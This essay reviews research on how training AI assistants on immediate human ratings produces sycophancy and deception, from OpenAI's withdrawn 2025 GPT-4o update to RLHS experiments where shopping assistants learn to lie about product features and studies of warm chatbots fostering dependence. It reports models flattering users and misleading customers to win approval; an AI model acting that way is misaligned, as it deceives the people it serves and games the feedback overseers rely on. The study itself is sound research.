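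The grading was also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found replies that Opus 4.5 had classified differently for no apparent reason, and others that gave identical advice but differed in whether they added something like "you know best". In one example, a tired user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply orders her to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also tells her to eat before returning to the report, but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means raters would prefer the first reply about 73% of the time.

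Opus 4.5 counted the first reply as distorting, but many people would call it more helpful, since she asked for a decision and got a sensible one. Preferring such replies isn't necessarily a forecasting error, and she would probably still approve of the reply after lunch.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

By then, OpenAI had seen the problems that can arise when thumbs-up ratings feed directly into training. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24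 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data were. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

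The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training on immediate ratings had made the model more flattering, people giving immediate ratings in the test would approve of the result. In the television example, a second group of buyers who had not yet received their sets would also have preferred the rosy answer.

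OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That fits the argument about optimisation, but the episode can't prove it because several things changed at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

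OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would hold back a model whose behaviour worried its testers, even if the A/B results were good. It kept user ratings, which are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and users often know this before anyone else.

### How much flattery people like

The Claude data and the GPT-4o episode do not show whether sycophancy itself raises ratings, because the answers also differed in many other ways. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to a flattering or an unflattering model.

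In the best-known of these, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. In the 2025 preprint of the same work, Cheng and colleagues give the differences between the two groups as percentages:

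| | Sycophantic version compared with critical version |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 9% higher |
| Belief that one had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 10% lower |

People who only read about a conflict and imagined being in it reacted the same way, and the effect on their judgement of who was right was larger. Participants also described the sycophantic model as fair or objective about as often as the critical one. They seem to have liked being told they were right without realising they would have been told this even if they were wrong.

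However, the study compared flattery with criticism, not with a balanced answer. A model that must find someone's behaviour unacceptable will sometimes be unfair, and people may have rated it lower for that. The difference in ratings therefore doesn't show how much a developer would gain by making an ordinary assistant more flattering.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, and three versions instructed to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to agree even at the expense of the facts. They first measured how often each version ended up with the right answer to a factual question after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the gently agreeable one 45% and the most agreeable one 9%.

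Then 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary assistant. Neither of the more agreeable versions did significantly better than the ordinary one.

So ratings like these would give developers little reason to make an ordinary assistant more flattering, but would discourage them from making it less flattering. The ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic. In tests where each question had two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, whereas an assistant that ignored the opinion would do so about half the time. Earlier training on people's preferences may have brought it close to the level of agreement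 people like best.

Users weren't clearly wrong to prefer it. The accuracy-first version may also have been curt, and Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately. They measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in discussions of policy, where there was often no right answer. In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so the more critical feedback had no measurable benefit. But the emails were simple, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and a harder task might have given a different result.

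People also dislike flattery once it becomes obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed 1,003 people scenarios about conflicts at work or in private life, with AI replies at five levels from critical to fawning. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth followed the same pattern, except in conflicts over personal relationships, where the most fawning replies seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones.

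This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' result, but differences between the two studies could explain the discrepancy. Yu and Rau's participants read replies about conflicts in a questionnaire, including some that glorified the user's point of view, and answered questions about whether the assistant was only trying to please. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live study were talking about their own lives, and nothing prompted them to suspect the model of flattery.

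If people mark down only the flattery they recognise, training on immediate ratings should make a model about as agreeable as it can be without making users suspicious. No experiment has tested this directly, but it would explain why Naveed and Fain's more agreeable versions gained nothing over the ordinary one, and why OpenAI's update, which went well past that point, lasted only a few days. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Blatant flattery is easier for users and developers to catch, so the sycophancy that remains may be harder to notice.

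Warning people about the flattery may not be enough to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot, but not its effect on them. A rater who has seen such a warning might score the answer lower and still end up sure that she was right in the quarrel.

All of these ratings were immediate. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave theirs straight after the conversation, before they could talk to the other person in the conflict. Some might have changed their minds if a friend had stopped calling over the next month. Others would probably have kept approving of the advice, because someone who never apologises doesn't find out how the other person would have responded.

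## Training on judgements made after the consequences

If early ratings reward the wrong answers, developers could ask people for ratings later instead. Companies that recommend news and videos have been moving toward this for years. They can see what people click on, but they have found that people are often not glad they clicked.

### Clicking on a story and liking it

Readers choose a news story by its headline, before reading the text. In *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, Lu, Zhang and Ma (2018) studied how readers' liking for a story changes once they read it, and found that the change depended on the story's quality. In a follow-up a year later, *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had 32 people browse lists of 15 stories on a phone. Whenever someone clicked on a story, the researchers asked how much they expected to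 like it, then showed them the text and asked how much they had liked it. Three experts had already labelled every story as high or low quality.

People clicked on 36% of the low-quality stories and 31% of the high-quality ones. On the commercial newsfeed that had supplied the stories, the click rates were 15% and 8%. Crowd workers rated the headlines of the low-quality stories as more enticing. The table gives average liking, on a five-point scale, for stories on the topics that interested each reader most.

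| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, after clicking | 3.49 | 3.90 |
| Reported, after reading | 2.99 | 3.81 |

Readers expected less of the low-quality stories but clicked on them more often. Clicks were therefore a poor guide to both their forecasts and their later judgements. A system trained on clicks alone would have learned to show people more of the stories that disappointed them.

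The absence of a click can mislead too. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) points out that many newsletter readers only scan the headlines, so a satisfied reader may not click on anything. Asking people about their interests in advance helps a little. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found that the stated interests of 698 news readers included their most-clicked category in 77% of cases, compared with 55% to 62% by chance, but overlapped little with their full set of most-clicked categories.

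### Asking people who have watched

YouTube says it first used clicks to measure satisfaction. In 2011 it realised that someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos and find only fans talking about the match. It added viewing time to its recommendation system in 2012, and the number of views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. A model trained on their answers predicts how other viewers would have rated videos, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers left out of the training.

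Other platforms have found that behaviour is a poor substitute for asking users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this figure to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, using this model to help rank videos increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%.

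*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Citing the theory of experienced utility, the researchers put a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", under some videos. Because clicks and viewing times vastly outnumber the answers, they trained a separate part of the ranking model on the answers alone. They then brought the main ranking closer to that part using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of options without a separate reward model. In a week-long test in two sections of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%.

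These judgements are made only slightly later. Kuaishou's question can appear after seven seconds of viewing, which may be long enough to judge a video of a cat falling off a sofa, because watching it is nearly the whole outcome. Someone who has just watched a video on fixing a boiler has not yet tried the repair, so she is rating the advice before she knows whether it works. YouTube recognises a related problem, that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it also uses human evaluators to judge whether a source is reliable.

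The choice of survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. One asked whether a video had been worth the viewer's time, another whether it matched her interests, and the third how likely she was to return for more posts like it. The third question, which asks for a forecast, best predicted whether people came back the next day, which is hardly surprising because it asks about coming back. People also return to things out of habit, so a company that chooses its question by how well it predicts return may end up measuring engagement again.

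### Few answers and distant causes

Few people answer. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond less than 2% of the time, so it gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Those who do answer may also be unusual. Fortune (2019) reported that the loyal fans of YouTube stars typically gave glowing survey responses, even for stars whose videos worried advertisers.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from TikTok, corrects for uneven survey response rates by estimating how likely each person was to answer and giving more weight to answers from people who rarely do. Suppose 1,000 fans and 1,000 other viewers see a survey. Among the fans, 90% are satisfied and 10% answer. Among the other viewers, 40% are satisfied and 2% answer. The platform receives 100 answers from fans, 90 of them favourable, and 20 from other viewers, 8 of them favourable, so satisfaction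 appears to be 82%. Counting each fan's answer 10 times and each other viewer's answer 50 times lowers the estimate to the true figure of 65%.

The correction works only if, within each group, people who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. If disappointed viewers close the app before the survey appears, no weighting can recover their opinions. The problem would be worse for a shopping assistant that learned from reviews, because only buyers can review a television. The reviews would leave out every customer whom an honest assistant had steered away from a bad purchase.

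A rating given after a month is also hard to attribute to one answer. By then the buyer may have asked the assistant twenty more questions, moved the sofa and argued with the delivery company. Suppose better advice raises the rating by 0.2 points on average, while other influences give ratings a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A developer who randomly assigned customers to the old or new advice would need about 900 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With a standard deviation of 0.5, which might be realistic straight after an answer, about 100 of each would be enough. At Kuaishou's response rate, 900 ratings would take more than nine million views. The developer would also have to wait a month for them and might have replaced the model by then.

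### Simulating the consequences

Liang and colleagues try to avoid the wait by showing raters a simulated outcome. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), appeared in 2025 and then in the proceedings of a language-technology conference in July 2026. In their main experiments, one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the outcomes, and they trained two smaller Llama models as shopping assistants. The procedure has five steps:

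1. *Interaction.* A simulated customer with a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to an assistant about three products. The assistant can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
2. *Decision.* The customer reasons about the conversation and buys one of the products or nothing.
3. *Outcome.* The simulator supplies what happens next, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
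4. *Rating.* The customer, who has dealt with two shops in this way, says which gave the better service.
5. *Training.* The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 such comparisons. They use either DPO or a reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Ordinary RLHF, in their comparison, leaves out the third step.

An immediate rating reflects the customer's foresight value, which depends on her own beliefs about the world, b(z). Liang and colleagues define *hindsight value* by replacing these with the simulator's beliefs, P:

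hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from P

Her state of mind, z, still appears in EU(s, z) because it affects what she does. If she believes a lie about 8K, she buys the television. But her belief no longer affects whether the television counts as having 8K. This changes the value of the rosy answer in the earlier example from 0.8 to −1.

This works only if the simulator doesn't see the answer being judged. A language model that has read "this set has 8K" may well describe a month of watching films in 8K. The lie would then improve the simulated outcome just as it improved the customer's forecast, so Liang and colleagues exclude the conversation from the simulator's prompt. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the assistant can't cause them by what it tells the customer.

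They also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation needs to go. Suppose each day counts for a fraction γ of the day before, and the best and worst possible days differ in value by D. If the rater sees N days of consequences, the days she doesn't see can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, seeing thirty days of consequences reduces this limit from 9D to about 0.4D. If γ is 0.99, the limit falls only from 99D to 73D. A month of hindsight may therefore be plenty for judging a choice of takeaway but far too little for judging a choice of career.

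### What the customer finds out

In what Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only some of the facts, typically whether the product she bought meets her requirement. In *oracle hindsight*, she learns all of them, including what the other products were like.

They measure success with a score they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the required feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, the older of the two assistants, with simulated customers. The satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

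| | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers gave almost perfect marks to the assistants trained on immediate ratings, but would have done better to buy nothing than to consult them. Training with hindsight made the assistants modestly useful. In two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while training with hindsight raised utility.

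Training with partial hindsight doesn't penalize deception that the user never discovers. In an example that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models have them, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight says that only the $950 model does. The customer buys it and gets her adjustable racks, so nothing she learns afterwards suggests that the assistant misled her. She has paid $180 too much, and the utility formula gives her a score of 770/950, or about 0.81. Oracle hindsight would have revealed that the $770 model also has adjustable racks.

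### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios drawn at random from their test set, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, with the share who returned it giving the regret rate.

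| | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer who asked users to rate the two assistants straight after the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Users of the RLHS assistant who were more satisfied at first also tended to get more true utility, but initial satisfaction had no significant relationship with utility for users of the RLHF assistant.

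True utility is the most convincing of these measures because it doesn't depend on anybody's rating. It also shows that the RLHS assistant didn't do well merely by talking people out of buying. A purchase can score at most 1, so an average of 0.43 means that at least 43% of the assistant's users bought something suitable.

The ratings are easier to question. Participants took about five minutes and were paid $1.10. The instructions assigned them a preference, such as wanting an 8K television, and their "hindsight" came from a message on a screen. Telling them that a product failed an absolute requirement also strongly hinted that their second rating should be low. The statistical tests count 200 people, but the assistants' replies were written in advance for only ten scenarios, so the evidence about the assistants is weaker than it looks from the very small p-values. However, the RLHS assistant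 was consistently ahead across those scenarios.

Customers who bought nothing received no further information. If an assistant wrongly told a customer that no set had 8K and she left without one, she never learned of the mistake and had no reason to lower her rating. Training with partial hindsight has the same problem, so it can fail to penalise an assistant that prevents good purchases by being too cautious.

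### Honesty outside the shop

Training on shopping conversations also changed how the assistants behaved on unrelated tests. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B. The first three rows come from the TrustLLM tests and the last two from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up information in a text.

| | Before this training | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
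| Accuracy on four tests of made-up information | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Changing answers to suit the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to give out private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Spotting made-up answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Spotting made-up content in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

On the last two tests, the methods differ mostly because RLHF made the model worse. The RLHF model scored 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing yes or no, while RLHS improved on the starting model by only 1 or 2 points. The other results are more encouraging, but the privacy figure is ambiguous. When the RLHS model did not refuse, it disclosed the right address 18% of the time, almost the same as the original model's 19%. It had mainly learned to refuse more often, which may be another sign of caution.

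Learning to mislead customers about televisions made a model worse at recognising falsehoods elsewhere. But the models tested were small ones released in 2023 and 2024, and the training data covered one narrow task. A larger model trained on many tasks at once might be affected less.

### How far to trust the simulated customer

No human supplied the ratings used for training. To check whether the simulated customer was a reasonable substitute for people, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten pairs of shops. The model agreed with the majority on all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten pairs, though, a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 20 attempts. The majority vote also hides how much people disagreed, since a shop that 16 of 30 people prefer counts as the winner.

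Simulated people have done less well in harder settings. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model simulating buyers predicted individual buyers' responses correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users with five AI researchers at 790 points in their work with coding assistants. When a researcher had corrected the assistant, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about 67% of the time.

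Two papers from October 2026 try to improve such simulations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026, Google Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology) trained simulated users on real conversations to produce private reactions and a rating after each of the assistant's replies. Used as rewards, these ratings worked as well as those from a separate AI judge and more than halved the computing needed for reinforcement learning. But the simulated users still rate each reply immediately, so making them more realistic might just mean they are misled in the same ways as real users.

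In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a model compares a simulated conversation with the real one, describes what the simulated user got wrong, and revises its description of that user. Developers could check simulated outcomes in a similar way. Real reviews written after a month are too scarce to train on directly, but a few thousand could show whether the simulated reviews were too favourable, much as YouTube tests its predictions against held-back survey answers.

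### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, which simulated outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings. But simulating whether a product has a listed feature is easy, and no such list exists for a career or a quarrel with a friend.

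Hiding the conversation from the simulator stops the assistant from misleading it, but training can still reward the assistant because of the simulator's existing mistakes. Suppose the simulator treats 60% of the sets in the shop as having 8K, when none do. With the same values as before, a purchase appears to be worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 on average, slightly more than leaving with nothing. Training would then favour whatever persuades the customer to buy, including a lie. A simulator that overrates one brand would likewise teach the assistant to recommend that brand.

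The measure of utility is also narrow, since a television with 8K and infuriating menus can score a perfect 1. Hindsight in these experiments corrects a false belief about a product's specification, which is a much simpler mistake than misjudging how quickly one will get used to a sharper picture. To correct the latter, the simulator would have to model how people adapt. Even then, a rater would be reading a description of a month with a television, not living through it. Her rating would be a better-informed forecast, and she might still give too much weight to whatever the description mentions.

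People already give luck too little weight when they judge decisions by their results, and the comparisons used in training can make this worse. Suppose a risky investment is worth 1 unit in 90% of cases and −20 in the other 10%, for an average of −1.1, while keeping the money in the bank is always worth 0. If each rater sees one simulated outcome and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, she prefers the advice to invest about 73% of the time when the investment paid off and almost never when it didn't. The advice to invest therefore wins about 66% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on them would learn to score it higher.

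Adding more raters wouldn't help, because the comparisons record how often the investment won but not how much it lost. It would be better to show every rater many outcomes at once, such as the results of 100 investors, ten of whom lost heavily, or to ask for scores and average them.

Finally, the theory assumes that the customer's underlying preferences stay fixed. They do in the experiments, because the simulated customer's instructions include the requirement for 8K. But an assistant could still earn good hindsight ratings from real buyers by changing what they want.

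### Raters who already look ahead

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, also think that raters judge answers by what they expect to happen next. Drawing on psychological research, they add that people compare an answer with what the model could have done instead. They conclude that training should treat a preference as a judgement about regret, not as a sign of how much reward an answer has already earned.

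Their main application is step-by-step reasoning. Imagine two half-finished solutions to a maths problem, neither of which has reached an answer. If only finished work earns a reward, both have earned nothing so far. A rater may still prefer the second because she can see that it is heading somewhere. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the starting model, Kim and colleagues define the regret of a step as

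regret = value of the best possible continuation − expected value after taking this step

If the best continuation has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer, and this step leaves the model with a 60% chance, the step's regret is 0.3. The second probability depends on how the model would actually continue, so a clever step can have high regret if the model is likely to make mistakes after it.

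Kim and colleagues' training method, RePO, is a variant of DPO. DPO scores a step by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. RePO also subtracts a term for how far the model that wrote the solution would stray from the best policy in later steps. Kim and colleagues report consistent improvements on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. These results fit their account of raters but don't establish it, since a training method can work well for other reasons.

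Two complete answers to the same question have the same best possible outcome, so ranking them by regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. Which future the rater imagines matters more than the choice between these measures. Kim and colleagues also suggest that people often prefer a decision that would usually have turned out well to one that turned out well by luck. The students who thought less of a surgeon's reasoning when his patient died were instead judging the decision by its result.

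Liang and colleagues view raters much as Kim and colleagues do but propose a different remedy. Kim and colleagues try to interpret the rater's forecast correctly, while Liang and colleagues' method, RLHS, replaces it with a simulated outcome. Interpretation should be enough when the rater can see where a solution is heading, as a good mathematician often can, but it can't correct a forecast that the answer has distorted. For example, a buyer who wrongly believes she has found an 8K television imagines a good month with it and no better alternative, so her rating implies almost no regret.

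Regret also requires knowing the alternatives, which partial hindsight doesn't reveal. The customer with the $950 dishwasher knew how her purchase had turned out, but had nothing to regret until she learned about the one for $770.

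## Ratings from one session and preferences after weeks of use

A buyer who has used her television for a while can judge the advice that led her to buy it. If she keeps using the shopping assistant for other things, she will also form an opinion of the assistant itself, and her first conversation with it may not predict that opinion well.

Novelty fades, so a joke about the size of her sofa will be funnier the first time than the tenth. Once she has learned to state her budget and ask for a table, she may also come to prefer a terse assistant that seemed rude at first. People are bad at predicting such changes, as Kahneman and Snell found when they served people the same food every day for a week. She may even start using the assistant more often while enjoying it less.

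### Liking and wanting

Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience *liking* and the motivation to seek or continue it *wanting*. The two usually go together, but experiments can separate them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward areas. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed the usual signs of pleasure, such as licking their lips, when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats more eager for food without making them enjoy it more.

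In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to anything that reminds them of the drug. These people then want the drug more, even if their liking for it stays the same or falls. The theory is about vulnerable people, and most drug users may never reach this state. Even among people who try heroin, only 25% to 40% become addicted.

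Liking is close to what *Back to Bentham?* calls instant utility, while wanting contributes to what it calls decision utility. If liking and wanting diverge, what someone keeps choosing is no longer a good guide to what she enjoys.

Wanting also has a narrower meaning in this research than in ordinary speech. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes a brief surge of desire, often set off by a cue, from wanting something because of a goal. A woman who plans to ask her assistant about mortgages wants to use it because of a goal. If she opens the app for no particular reason when her phone lights up, that is closer to a surge of desire.

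### A month with a warm chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate when people use a chatbot that behaves like a friend. It used five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, claimed to have emotions and past experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

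To do this, they trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding half or all of the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting half or all of it made the model colder. The fifth version was the unaltered model. They used a vector instead of written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can get a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, instructed models' scores on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking changed by about 4 points, while strongly steered models' scores changed by less than 0.25.

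The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults in the UK. Each talked to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about UK policy. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the month. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Average lead of the warm versions | Over the month |
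|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Lead shrank |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Lead grew |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank because people tired of them and got used to the cold ones. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these changes narrowed the lead by 6.8 points. If the trend continued, the lead would vanish after about a dozen more sessions, though a month of data can't show whether it would.

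The warm versions' ratings never fell below the others', so the first session's ratings gave the right order but overstated the gap. This could change a developer's choice if warmth has a drawback. Suppose the warm version is less accurate, and users would mind this as much as losing 6 points of engagingness. A developer who relied on ratings from the first session would choose the warm version, but one who waited until the twentieth session would not. Such a drawback is plausible, because the same vector also made the model more sycophantic. At strengths slightly beyond those in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end.

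People liked moderate warmth best, and rated the half-strength version above the full-strength one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found the typical 2025 model about as warm as Llama with a little over a quarter of the vector added. Commercial models were therefore already fairly close to the warmth people liked best.

Ratings of helpfulness were steadier overall, but over the month, ratings of personal conversations fell relative to those of conversations about policy.

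The growing sadness is harder to interpret. It increased for all versions, by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster for the warmer ones. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. The statement they rated, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", then referred to the end of all their conversations, not just that week's. Some of the increase may therefore be an ordinary reaction to a farewell.

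Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in people's behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time but earned no extra money. Among those who had used the AI for a month, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness than those who didn't (66 against 36). People who had used warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who had used cold ones, but they rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

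In a second study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half those of people who had a month of conversations, and the warmth of the version they had used made no significant difference to their later interest in AI companionship. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so those who signed up for a month of conversations may have been keener on chatbots from the start.

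The month of conversations did not noticeably improve well-being. Emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so any effect of warmth was probably tiny. People were in a slightly better mood after a warm conversation than after a cold one, but this benefit also faded. Those who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. The main trial can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it used one.

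### Wanting it more while liking it less

Some people may respond differently from the average, so Kirk and colleagues estimated trends for each participant. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the AI, and wanting by how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

| | Liked it more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
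| Wanted it less | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues interpret the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependence. But this classification uses only the direction of each trend. It groups a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness about losing the chatbot rose slightly with one who had come to dislike it and couldn't bear to lose it.

The group is also smaller than it would be if liking and wanting changed independently. Overall, 68.2% wanted the AI more and 41.1% liked it less, so 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would then have done both. Liking and wanting therefore still tended to change in the same direction.

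The random assignment provides better evidence, because the differences it shows can't be due to the kind of people who signed up. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into the group that wanted the AI more and liked it less. When Kirk and colleagues compared warm, personal conversations with cold, political ones, the figure was one in 11. Both figures depend on the question about sadness, which asks about a feeling at the end of the week, while Robinson and Berridge's theory is about sudden urges. Participants also had a fixed schedule, so nobody could show that they wanted the AI more by using it more.

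### When the appeal doesn't fade

Repeated use doesn't always make a chatbot less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people in the United States. Some were given a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI and discussed personal topics with it every other day, while the rest had no AI. People with the sycophantic version felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial this feeling declined.

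The studies differed in several ways that could explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation instead of once a week, and all of their participants discussed their own lives. People may also tire more slowly of being agreed with than of being joked with.

The sycophantic AI did make people slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Its users rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI, though they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that this happened because users had begun to compare other people with the AI. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, but for users of the sycophantic AI this gap was only 0.13.

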